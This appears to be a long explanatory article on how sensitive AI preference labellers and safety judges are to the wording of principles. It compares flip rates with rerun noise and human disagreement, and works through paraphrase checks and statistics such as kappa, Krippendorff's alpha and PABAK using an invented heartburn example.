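# Measuring how much AI preference labels depend on the wording of principles, compared with real disagreement about content

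## What are AI preference labels, and why can two of them differ?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or language model picked as the better one. Developers train chatbots on hundreds of thousands of these labels. At first people made all the comparisons, but since 2022 developers have also used language models to make them. The model receives a prompt, two responses and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response, and then chooses one of the responses. Many papers call a model in this role a judge, but "AI labeller" is plainer and distinguishes the model from human labellers.

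AI preference labels depend partly on how the principle is worded. Rewording the principle changes some labels even when its meaning stays the same. People who compare the same pairs of responses also disagree with each other, as expected. The size of the wording effect can therefore only be interpreted relative to the size of human disagreement, and it is easy to get that comparison wrong.

### From labels to a trained model

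The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model generates two responses to a prompt, a person picks one, and after many such picks the developer trains a second model to predict them. This second model, which goes by the name of reward model or preference model, gives any response a numerical score. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the standard formula for turning scores into predictions. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₀, the probability that y₁ wins is

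P(y₁ beats y₀ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training adjusts r until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, while keeping it close to its starting point.

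The preference model is trained only on which response was chosen. Buyl and colleagues point out that this choice does not capture the reason for it. A label that reflects a strong preference therefore looks the same in the training data as one that resulted from an accident of phrasing.

In AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons instead of a person, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. One reason to use a model is that it is cheaper. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labelling with a model cost less than a tenth as much as labelling with people.

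### The labelling step in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced written principles into this step. The details of its method still explain most of what can go wrong. The method kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model for all the labels on harmlessness. In the first phase, a model criticised and revised its own answers. The preference labels came in the second phase, as follows.

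The revised model produced two responses to a prompt that people or another model had written to provoke bad behaviour. A separate model, the labeller, then received a few worked examples followed by a multiple-choice question in the same format. The question contained the conversation, one principle, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison.

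They took the probabilities the labeller assigned to (A) and (B), without needing it to write out a letter, and rescaled them to add up to one. If the labeller put 0.30 on (A), 0.20 on (B) and the rest on other continuations, the label became 0.6 for (A) and 0.4 for (B). This is a soft label, whereas a hard label would be 1 for (A) and 0 for (B). Soft labels worked much better in their training runs. When they let the labeller reason in writing first, the reasoning usually settled on one answer and the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so they limited those labels to between 40 and 60 percent. The final preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.

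The random draw mixes principles that differ in content with principles that differ mostly in wording. Among the 16, one is about what suits children and families, and another is about toxicity, racism and sexism. Two others are nearly the same. One reads "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless." The other reads "Which of the assistant responses is most harmless, helpful, and honest?" and adds an instruction to choose on those criteria. A pair of responses might get different labels under these two, and nobody could tell why from the data. An idea that appears in several principles also gets drawn more often, which gives it more weight. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a constitution from statements by about a thousand Americans and merged near-duplicates for this reason.

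Bai and colleagues reported that drawing from many principles made the preference model more robust than using one principle throughout. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) suggested labelling every pair under every principle and averaging the results. They said this might give better data, but did not try it because of the computation required. With their nine principles and 97,706 pairs, it would have taken about 880,000 queries.

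Averaging each label over all the principles would probably have made the labels less noisy without changing what the preference model learns on average. The training loss is linear in the label's probabilities, so using one random principle per pair pushes the model, on average, in the same direction as the averaged label would. Wording is a bigger concern when a developer uses a single wording for every pair, because no other wording can offset any bias it introduces.

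Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2023) still described one principle per comparison. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles with a long explanatory document, which Claude uses to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Other researchers still use a single written criterion. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) have a model score each response from 1 to 10, once with an explicit criterion and once without it, and build preference pairs from the gaps between the scores.

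### A running example

Suppose a 52-year-old user writes: "I've had heartburn most nights for a month. Is it serious?"

The frank response reads, "Probably not. Frequent heartburn is usually acid reflux, and a two-week course of an over-the-counter acid reducer often settles it. Occasionally the cause is an ulcer or, rarely, cancer, so see a doctor soon if you lose weight or have trouble swallowing."

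The cautious response is: "I can't tell what is causing this. Heartburn that keeps coming back for a month deserves a proper examination, so please book an appointment with your doctor before you try any treatment."

The labeller has to choose between them under one principle, which comes in three wordings:

- Original: "Choose the response that is more honest, as long as it does not put the user at risk of harm."
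- Synonym version: "Select the answer that is more truthful, provided it does not expose the user to a risk of harm."
- Reordered version: "As long as it does not put the user at risk of harm, choose the response that is more honest."

The example is invented, but real principles can conflict in this way. Anthropic's 2023 list contains a principle in favour of the response that "least gives the impression of medical authority or expertise", which points to the cautious response. The constitution drawn from public input, which Anthropic (2023) also published, contains one in favour of the response that is "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible", which arguably points to the frank response.

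### Six reasons for a different label

Two labels on the heartburn pair can differ because of a rerun, the order of the responses, the wording of the principle, a change of labeller, a different reading of a vague term, or different values.

In the simplest case, someone sends the identical prompt twice and gets two different labels. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and a labeller that reasons in writing can reason differently each time. Setting the temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero does not guarantee identical output, so Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran every prompt three times at temperature zero before testing anything else. Wang and colleagues also query their labeller three times and keep the median score. Human annotators can vary too, and one who misses the line about trouble swallowing might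 well catch it on another day.

A label can depend on which response the labeller sees first. The same cautious response may win when listed as (A) but lose when listed as (B). Lee and colleagues found this bias, especially in smaller models, and dealt with it by running each pair in both orders and averaging the two results.

Two labels can also differ because of wording, when the pair, the order and the labeller stay the same and only the phrasing of the instruction changes. The change can be tiny. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) compares a question asking whether a statement is "factually correct" with one asking whether it is "accurate", both to be answered yes or no. Weng and colleagues replace "must not" with "is prohibited from" in a safety policy, or move the exceptions to the front. Some published comparisons change more than the phrasing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026)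 uses two prompts that both ask for a verdict of A, B or tie, but only one tells the model to think step by step. If the verdict changes, the cause may be the extra reasoning rather than the phrasing. The synonym version above carries a milder form of the same risk, since "truthful" and "honest" don't mean exactly the same thing, and deciding when a rewording keeps the meaning requires separate tests.

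Switching to another labeller, whether a model or a person, can change a preference label for several reasons at once. Two labellers may make different random errors, differ in how sensitive they are to the order of the responses, understand the principle differently, or consider different things important. Their raw disagreement alone does not show which of these differences caused it.

A vague term allows several readings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the rule "minimize harm", where harm may mean only physical injury or may also include emotional and reputational damage. In the heartburn case, a labeller who has direct injury in mind will decide that the frank response does not put the user "at risk of harm" and pick it. One who counts the chance that a reassured user postpones a necessary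 visit will pick the other. The user's prompt can also be vague. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a request to pretend to be a database server, which received two fair attempts, one describing itself as a server in plain English and the other showing a command prompt.

Two people who read a principle the same way can still prefer different responses because their values differ. Both may agree that the frank response carries a slight risk of delay, but one thinks an adult is owed a straight answer and the other thinks no chatbot should reassure anybody about a symptom it cannot examine. Buyl and colleagues use a similar case, a tired user who asks for a diagnosis, to show that the preferred response depends on how an annotator ranks accuracy, referral to experts and the patient's peace of mind. They call this latitude discretion and argue that it is unavoidable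 because principles conflict. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) goes further and treats every preference label as an act of interpretation, whether a person or a model produces it. That description fits the heartburn pair, though it may be too strong for a simpler choice, such as one between two lists of hot-pot ingredients.

### Wording effect and content disagreement

The wording effect is how much labels change when a principle is reworded without changing its meaning, beyond how much they change when the labeller is simply rerun. Weng and colleagues and Bellibatlu and colleagues both measure it this way, using the labeller's disagreement with itself as the baseline. Both the rewording comparison and the rerun comparison have to keep the responses in the same order or cancel out the effect of order.

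Content disagreement is stable disagreement about which response is better. Two labellers disagree about content if their answers differ and each would give the same answer again, with the responses in either order and the principle in any faithful wording. The disagreement can come from different values or different readings, provided each labeller keeps to one reading, but not from slips. Zhang and colleagues sort the causes of human disagreement into underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors, and this definition is meant mainly to exclude errors.

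The effects of wording and content can overlap, because a change in wording can change a label by changing how the model interprets a principle. He and colleagues warn that a model may switch unpredictably between a narrow and a broad reading of "harm". If the switch happens from one run to the next, it counts as variation between reruns. If it happens because a reordered version of the principle puts the risk of harm first, it counts as a wording effect, even though sensible people could disagree about which reading is right.

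### Why a flip rate needs a yardstick

Suppose an AI labeller judges a thousand pairs like the heartburn one, first under the original principle and then under the reordered version, and 8% of the labels change. At the scale of Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data, that would be about 14,600 labels. The new word order accounts for all of the changes if labels never change when the labeller is rerun with the same wording, but for only about one percentage point if 7% change on such a rerun.

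It also matters which pairs flip. Suppose the labeller gives the frank response a probability of 0.53 under the original wording and 0.47 under the reordered one. The hard label flips, although both probabilities are close to 0.5. The same six-point drop from 0.90 would not flip the label. An 8% flip rate is much less worrying if the flipped pairs are all near-ties than if they include pairs on which every informed person would agree.

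Finally, the flip rate can be compared with a human baseline, the rate at which people disagree with each other on the same kind of pairs. A flip rate of 8% would make wording a bigger influence on the label than the choice of person if the baseline were 3%, but it would seem minor if the baseline were 30%. This comparison favours the labeller, because two people differ in their values as well as in their mistakes, while the flip rate compares one labeller with itself. We should therefore expect the flip rate to be lower than the baseline, and a lower rate does not by itself show that the wording is harmless.

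## When do two wordings state the same principle?

Measuring wording effects requires showing that the paraphrases keep the principle's meaning, because a labeller that changes its answer when the meaning changes is following instructions. To test this, one research group asked people to rate the rewrites, and another ran a mechanical check on its wordings.

### Certification by human raters

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, the current version of their study of safety judges, used human raters. Their AI labellers read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then return a verdict of safe or unsafe. Another model rewrote the policy, and three annotators compared rewrites with the original on six dimensions. For the heartburn principle, the dimensions would come out roughly like this:

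- Force: must the labeller choose the more honest response, or only lean towards it?
- Scope: which responses and which kinds of harm does the principle cover?
- Exceptions: what overrides honesty?
- Burden of proof: does someone have to show that the frank response is risky, or that it is safe?
- Default rule: which response wins if the labeller cannot tell whether there is a risk?
- Implied threshold: how serious must the harm be before it matters?

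The annotators marked each dimension as preserved, weakened or broken before giving an overall judgment, so that a general impression would not influence the detailed ratings. A rewrite passed if all three annotators marked all six dimensions as preserved. Of the rewrites meant to keep the meaning, 97% passed the first time, and the model redid the rest until they passed.

The unanimity rule is strict, but a 97% pass rate is strong evidence that the rewrites kept their meaning only if the annotators would have caught a change. Weng and colleagues also had them rate rewrites designed to change the meaning, and the annotators judged that 30% of these preserved all six dimensions. Weng and colleagues present this as a 70% success rate for the deliberate changes. The pass rates alone don't show whether the model failed to change anything that mattered in the other 30% or the annotators missed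 real changes. If they missed real changes, a pass is weaker evidence than the unanimity rule suggests.

The six dimensions also suit a safety policy better than a preference principle. A policy forbids things, so the main question is when a violation occurs. The heartburn principle compares two responses on honesty, and none of the six dimensions directly covers whether "truthful" means the same as "honest". An annotator could treat that as a question of scope, but might not think to do so.

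Unanimity is also limited because the annotators may share a reading that the labeller lacks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Someone who always reads it as "informative" will look consistent. Three annotators who share that reading could accept "informative" as a synonym for "helpful" when other readers would reject it.

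### Five types of rewrite

Weng and colleagues sorted their rewrites into five main types, three meant to preserve everything and two meant to change one dimension. Here is each type applied to the original principle, "Choose the response that is more honest, as long as it does not put the user at risk of harm."

| Type | Heartburn principle, rewritten | Meant to keep the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
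| Syntax | "The response to choose is the one that is more honest, as long as it does not put the user at risk of harm." | Yes |
| Synonyms | "Select the answer that is more truthful, provided it does not expose the user to a risk of harm." | Yes |
| Moved exception | "As long as it does not put the user at risk of harm, choose the response that is more honest." | Yes |
| Weakened force | "Lean towards the response that is more honest, as long as it does not put the user at undue risk of harm." | No |
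| Reversed framing | "Reject the response that is less honest, unless the other one puts the user at risk of harm." | No |

The two versions in the last row differ only when the labeller is unsure whether the frank response is safe, so they are easy to mistake for paraphrases. Under both, the labeller picks the frank response if it is clearly safe and the cautious one if the frank one is clearly risky. But "as long as it does not" suggests that the labeller should establish that the frank response is safe before picking it, while "unless" suggests picking it if no one has found a risk. Weng and colleagues exclude reversed framing from their certified rewrites because it can change the default verdict in borderline cases.

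Rewrites that change a principle's meaning are a useful control, because a labeller that ignored the principle would give the same verdicts under every paraphrase and look perfectly stable. Weng and colleagues therefore compared a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. Every labeller they tested changed many verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so their verdicts did depend on the policy.

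Synonyms can change a principle's meaning, even in the paper's own example. The original clause reads "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization," and the synonym version reads "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." The problem is the change from "authorization" to "consent", though the change from "must not" to "is prohibited from" looks harmless. Consent usually comes from the person the data is about, whereas authorization could come from an employer or an administrator. A labeller might reasonably judge an agent differently under the two clauses if a manager had approved the disclosure and the customer had not.

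### Does moving an exception preserve the meaning?

Moving the exception to the front produced the largest excess flip rates among the certified rewrites for two of the four main labellers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Weng and colleagues argue that a safety policy is a decision rule, and that moving an exception doesn't change the default or the exception's force or scope. In their view, the order of clauses does not imply priority, and a labeller is supposed to apply the whole policy. They concede that putting an exception first may make an obligation more salient.

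In one of their cases, an agent had republished copyrighted material from a public health website, and human annotators labeled this safe under both a strict and a lenient standard. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed all three times under the original policy. When the exception was moved to the front, it labeled the case unsafe and cited the rule against sharing private information without verified authorization. The material was public, so that rule did not apply, however prominent the exception was. The synonym version of the policy also flipped the verdict, so the position of the exception cannot be the whole explanation.

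A more serious objection is that the published example of a moved exception changes the logic as well as the order. The original clause forbids sharing without authorization, which makes authorization necessary. The rewrite begins, "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable," which makes authorization sufficient as well. Suppose an agent has permission to share a customer's address but carelessly sends it over a public channel. The original clause neither forbids nor permits this, but the rewrite seems to permit it.

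The heartburn version in the table avoids this problem because it only swaps two halves of a sentence. In a principle this short, a "moved exception" is hardly different from a change in "syntax". A longer version could change the meaning: "First set aside any response that puts the user at risk of harm. Then choose the more honest of those that remain." A labeller that sees some risk in both responses would have nothing left to choose from. The original is unclear about that case, but it does not require the labeller to discard both.

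People are also sensitive to emphasis. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. They treat consistency across equivalent wordings as one sign that a human annotator has a genuine preference. By that standard, it seems right to count flips under plain reorderings as wording effects and to leave out rewrites that add a permission or a new step. Where a rewrite is hard to classify, researchers can report results both with and without it, as Weng and colleagues did. Under certified rewrites, 18–43% of flips were on clear-cut cases when moved exceptions were included, and 15–34% when they were excluded.

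### A mechanical audit and the version before it

For *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote five instructions for each of four tasks, which gives ten possible pairs per task and forty in total. A deterministic audit checks that both instructions in a pair ask for the same set of answers, that neither reverses the meaning of an answer, that both name the quality the task is about, and that they are not near-duplicates.

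An audit like this takes little effort, and anyone can rerun it, but it cannot establish that a competent reader would take the two instructions as the same question. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume equivalence and that no human or model scored the forty pairs for that release. The assumption could fail in practice. Their preference instructions ask variously for the "better" response, the one "of higher quality" and the "stronger" one. A labeller could find the frank heartburn answer stronger as an explanation and still think the cautious one better for the user.

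The benchmark's first version, whose data were withdrawn, helps explain the checks. Most of its factuality instructions asked whether a statement was correct, but one asked whether the response contained factual errors, so YES meant incorrect. A labeller that judged the same statement correctly under both kinds of instruction answered YES to one and NO to the other, and the scoring recorded a flip.

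This one reversed instruction produced an apparent flip rate of about 37% for eight of the nine labellers. Once the researchers translated the answers onto a common scale, each of those eight labellers' answers were consistent every time. The uniform flip rate was a clue that the reversal had caused the flips, since models from different companies are unlikely to be sensitive to wording to exactly the same degree. A model had already screened the pairs for equivalence, rejecting six but accepting the one with the reversed instruction.

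Handling a reversed question is a matter of comprehension, so it needs its own test, with the answers translated first. The case for keeping reversed questions is that a developer may want to know whether a labeller can handle them, and Bellibatlu and colleagues note that leaving out such hard pairs can only raise measured consistency.

Even faithful paraphrases can give a false result if researchers assign them to statements badly. While rebuilding the benchmark, the team used the instruction pairs in a fixed rotation while correct and incorrect statements alternated. The two patterns overlapped, so some instructions appeared mostly with correct statements and others mostly with incorrect ones. Comparing the instructions would then have picked up differences between the statements. The released version assigns the pairs at random, balanced by correct answer.

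The withdrawn version had the opposite problem on preference questions. Eight of the nine labellers always answered A, whatever the wording, so they scored perfect consistency. It is unclear from the data whether they favoured the first position or the better response usually came first. Either way, the score did not measure the effect of wording.

### Rewording the principle or the rest of the prompt

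Besides stating the principle, a labelling prompt may assign a role, ask for reasoning and specify the form of the answer. If rewording one of these other parts flips a label, that is a problem for the developer, but it is not evidence that the label depends on the wording of the principle.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires prompt variants to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The paper's study of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, shows why. Four prompt variants accounted for 2.7% of the variance in estimated accuracy. Messing excluded a fifth, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. If that variant had been kept and those responses scored as wrong, prompts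 would have accounted for 70% of the variance.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* breaks this rule. Its two prompts describe the labeller as "an impartial judge" and "a fair and unbiased evaluator", which are reasonable paraphrases, but only the second prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, but because of this difference, the changes cannot be attributed to wording alone.

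Leaving out the word "only" may be enough to distort a comparison of wordings. Two of the relevance instructions in *JudgeSense* ask for A or B without telling the labeller to write nothing else. In the comparison using these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers 33% of the time in one arm and 12% in the other, and the scoring counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret that result as sensitivity to wording.

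The two benchmarks also reword different things. *JudgeSense* mostly varies the sentence around the criterion, which is a word or short phrase such as "coherence" or "better". Weng and colleagues reword the policy itself and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Their results are therefore more relevant to how a written principle affects labels, although their labellers judge one record at a time rather than choosing between two responses.

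### A fixed set of wordings or a sample

Even if all the paraphrases are faithful, the conclusions a researcher can draw depend on whether those paraphrases are the only wordings of interest or represent others that someone might have written.

If a study treats its wordings as a fixed set, its conclusions apply only to those wordings. That is enough for a developer choosing between two drafts of a principle. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat their five instructions per task as fixed and say that their results describe sensitivity to "these rewordings". They can't rank the five instructions because each item appears under only one pair of them, so differences between instructions are mixed with differences between items.

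If the wordings are a sample, the researcher can ask how far the labels would move if another careful author had written the principle. Messing models prompt variants in this way, which requires that any of them could have stood in for any other. Leaving out the effects of labeller, temperature and reruns, the variance of an average over N items and V wordings is

variance ≈ σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × wording)/(N·V)

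The first term reflects differences between items, the second reflects wordings that shift all the labels in one direction, and the third reflects wordings that affect some items more than others. Adding items shrinks the first and third terms but not the second. If the share of labels favouring cautious responses varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a developer who uses one wording has an uncertainty of at least 3 points, even with a million pairs. Averaging over five wordings lowers that minimum to about 1.3 points.

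Messing found the same pattern in comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbot responses. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals based on one labeller and one prompt contained the average result over three labellers and five prompts only 78% of the time. They contained it more often with 100 comparisons, because more data narrowed the interval around the result for that one labeller and prompt, even when that result was far from the average. Some of the error comes from the choice of labeller rather than the wording of the prompt.

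Sampling is difficult because nobody has a list of all faithful wordings to draw from. Five variants written by one researcher may resemble each other more than five written by five lawyers would. Five is also a small sample. If wording effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Weng and colleagues get many more wordings by generating rewrites for each record, but a single model wrote them all. They also started from one base policy. When they tried a second, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four main labellers to the most sensitive, so results from many paraphrases of one policy may not generalise well to another.

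## How are flip rates and agreement across wordings calculated?

Several statistics are called "flip rate", and one can be three times as large as another on the same labels. In this invented example, an AI labeller judges ten items three times under each of the three wordings of the heartburn principle. Each item is a prompt with a frank and a cautious response. F means the labeller picked the frank response, and C means it picked the cautious one.

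| Item | Original | Synonym version | Reordered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | F F F | F F F | F F F |
| 4, 5 and 6 (each) | C C C | C C C | C C C |
| 7 | F F F | F F F | C C C |
| 8 | F F F | F F F | C F F |
| 9 | C C F | C C C | F F C |
| 10 | F F F | C F F | F F F |

### Five ways to count flips

Most studies run each wording once, so take only the first letter in each cell for now. The simplest statistic is the share of items whose label differs between two wordings, v and w. With N items, and y(i, v) for the label of item i under wording v, it is

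flip rate(v, w) = (number of items with y(i, v) ≠ y(i, w)) / N

The original and the synonym version differ only on item 10, so the flip rate is 10%. The original and the reordered version differ on items 7, 8 and 9 (30%), and the two rewrites differ from each other on items 7 to 10 (40%). Weng and colleagues count flips between an original policy and each rewrite. Bellibatlu and colleagues report agreement instead, so a score of 0.93 in their tables is a flip rate of 7%.

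V wordings give V(V − 1)/2 such comparisons. Their average is the mean pairwise flip rate, here (10 + 30 + 40)/3 = 26.7%. It is the chance that two different wordings, picked at random, disagree on a randomly picked item. Adding more wordings of the same kind makes this figure more precise but doesn't tend to raise or lower it.

The share of items that flip at least once, 40% here, grows with the number of wordings. Suppose nine out of ten possible wordings would give F on some item. Two random wordings then disagree on it 18% of the time, but the chance of seeing at least one disagreement is 41% with five wordings and 65% with ten. Using more wordings will therefore give a higher share for an equally sensitive labeller.

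A study of identical reruns shows the size of the gap, using the same formulas with runs in place of wordings. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature zero. Two runs disagreed on 6.4% of items on average, but 20% of items flipped at least once. The 6.4% is the 20% multiplied by the average disagreement on the items that flipped, which was 32%. Ayyagari recommends reporting these two factors separately, because labellers can differ in one and not the other. On a set of 80 prompts, about 21% of items flipped for Gemini and 7.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two models' runs disagreed at similar rates on the items that flipped.

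A fourth statistic is the share of labels that differ from an item's most common label. If that label appears max(n) times among V wordings, the item scores

1 − max(n)/V

and the study averages this over items. Items 7 to 10 each have one label out of three in the minority, so the result is 13.3%. With two possible labels and three wordings, this share is always exactly half the mean pairwise flip rate and a third of the share that flips at least once.

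*The Coin Flip Judge?* uses this formula for its "flip rate", with 50 runs per item instead of different wordings, and reports an average of 13.6%. It concludes that about one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun. That estimate is too low because the formula compares each run with the majority, while a rerun replaces one run with another, and either could be in the minority. The chance that two runs differ is between one and two times the minority share, so the correct figure is between 13.6% and 27.2%.

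The fifth statistic is the share of items whose majority label, taken over several runs, differs between wordings. In the table, rewording with synonyms changes no majority, because the flip on item 10 happened in only one run of three. Reordering changes two majorities, on items 7 and 9, for a rate of 20%. Using majorities filters out much of the randomness in single runs, but it doesn't describe the labels a developer gets from running each item once. It also misses partial changes like the one on item 8.

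### Agreement beyond chance

Two wordings would agree on many items even if the labeller never read the responses. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the labels under each wording kept their frequencies but were assigned to items at random. For the original and reordered versions, p_o is 0.7. The labeller picks F on 60% of items under the original and on 50% under the reordered version, so p_e = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 and κ = 0.4. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

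Cohen's kappa compares two wordings at a time. Fleiss' kappa covers several by averaging agreement over all pairs of wordings and pooling the label frequencies. In the table, average agreement is 73.3%, and 16 of the 30 first-run labels are F. Expected agreement is (16/30)² + (14/30)² = 50.2%, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.46.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, here the mean pairwise flip rate of 26.7%. D_e is the chance that two labels drawn without replacement from the pool of 30 are different. That is 2 × 16 × 14 / (30 × 29) = 51.5%, which gives α = 0.48. The small gap between alpha and Fleiss' kappa comes from drawing without replacement and disappears in large samples. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) got 0.79 for versions of both statistics on 1,994 items with three human annotators each. Alpha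 has the practical advantage of still working when some items lack a label under some wordings.

For two labellers and unordered labels, alpha and Cohen's kappa are approximately equal, although Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) write in *Reliability without Validity* that they coincide. They differ because alpha pools the two labellers' label frequencies and kappa keeps them separate. For the original and reordered versions, alpha is 0.42 and kappa is 0.40.

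For ratings, all of these statistics treat a move from 4 to 5 as being as bad as a move from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa penalises disagreements by their size:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w(a, b) · o(a, b) / Σ w(a, b) · e(a, b)

The sums run over all combinations of a rating a under one wording and a rating b under the other. For each combination, o(a, b) is the observed share of items, e(a, b) is the share expected by chance, and w(a, b) is the penalty. A move from 1 to 5 gets 16 times the penalty of a move from 4 to 5 if the penalty is quadratic, (a − b)², and four times if it is linear, |a − b|.

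The weighting makes a difference in practice. When Bellibatlu and colleagues had 25 AI labellers rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 under two wordings, median exact agreement was 0.76 and median quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.82, so most of the changes were small. But the two figures are on different scales, so the difference between them isn't meaningful by itself.

### The effect of label frequencies

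Kappa can be very different for the same flip rate. Suppose two wordings agree on 90 of 100 items in each of two datasets. In one dataset they favour the first response 60% and 56% of the time, and in the other 95% and 93%.

| | 60% and 56% | 95% and 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Both wordings pick the first response | 53 items | 89 items |
| Both pick the second response | 37 items | 1 item |
| The wordings disagree | 10 items | 10 items |
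| Agreement expected by chance | 51.2% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the second dataset, at least one wording picks the second response on 11 items, but both do so on only one of them. Kappa is low because the labeller doesn't reliably pick out the same exceptions under both wordings. On the scale Han and colleagues use, the first dataset's kappa of 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement and the second's 0.12 as "slight", although exactly ten labels change in each.

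Published kappas can be zero or slightly negative even when two people almost always agree. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, asked two people to check 400 test situations for a benchmark on how chatbots use remembered preferences. The two agreed on whether the user's request was natural and answerable in 97.75% of cases, but kappa was −0.010. One person rejected three situations and the other rejected six different ones. With those label frequencies, the expected agreement by chance is 97.77%, slightly more than the two achieved. On another question, one person accepted all 200 cases and the other accepted 199. Kappa was exactly 0, as it always is when one person uses a single label and the other does not.

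AI labels have the same problem. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), two panels of AI labellers classified prompts, and kappa was close to zero or slightly negative on four collections where over 99% of the labels were the same. Weighting kappa doesn't fix this. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which is about extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, one set of ratings had 78.6% exact agreement and never differed by more than one point, yet its weighted kappa was −0.11.

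Researchers disagree about which measure to use in such cases. *Code as a Weapon* treats raw agreement as the right summary when labels are this skewed. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) calls kappa the more honest figure for a case with 95.1% agreement, 93.0% expected by chance and a kappa of 0.29. I think each is right for a different question. The flip rate measures how many training labels would change. Kappa is more useful for checking whether a labeller picks out the same rare cases under both wordings, as it should when it screens for unsafe behaviour.

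Others replace kappa with statistics that skew doesn't depress. PABAK, which *RupeeBias* (2026) uses to check translations, sets chance agreement at 1/k for k answer options:

PABAK = (k · p_o − 1) / (k − 1)

With two options, PABAK is 2p_o − 1, so it is raw agreement on a different scale. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports Gwet's AC1 alongside PABAK. AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls as labels become more skewed, so AC1 rises to 0.89 in the second dataset, where kappa falls to 0.12. If a study reports only one of these coefficients, its choice can make the same ten flips look alarming or harmless.

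Kappa for preference labels, unlike kappa for safety verdicts, depends on how the choices are coded. Suppose the frank response wins 95% of the time under one wording and 93% under the other, and the two wordings agree on 90% of items. If the labels are "frank" and "cautious", kappa is 0.12. If the frank response is instead placed first on a random half of the items and the labels are "first" and "second", each label appears about half the time. Chance agreement then falls to about 50% and kappa rises to about 0.80, though no choice has changed. A kappa for preference labels therefore can't be interpreted unless the paper says what the labels stand for. Coding by content makes sense if the worry is that a rewording favours cautious responses. If the pairs don't share a contrast like frank versus cautious, "first" and "second" in random order are adequate labels, but kappa then adds little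 information beyond the flip rate.

### Ties, missing answers, order and answer options

If the labeller may call a tie, the flip rate depends on how the study counts changes between a win and a tie. Suppose that out of 100 items, two wordings pick the same winner on 80, pick opposite winners on 4, and give a winner and a tie on 16. The flip rate is 20% if every change counts as a full flip, as in Ayyagari's definition. It is 12% if a change to or from a tie counts as half a flip, and 4.8% (4 of 84) if the study drops all items with a tie.

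Dropping ties can hide changes in the labels, because instructions can affect how often a labeller declares a tie. Zhao and colleagues gave AI labellers increasingly firm instructions to ignore citations when comparing two answers. The firmer instructions stopped citations from making worse answers win, but they also produced ties where human annotators had agreed that one answer was better. Those instructions differ in content, so this is not a wording effect, but a flip rate without ties would have missed most of the change.

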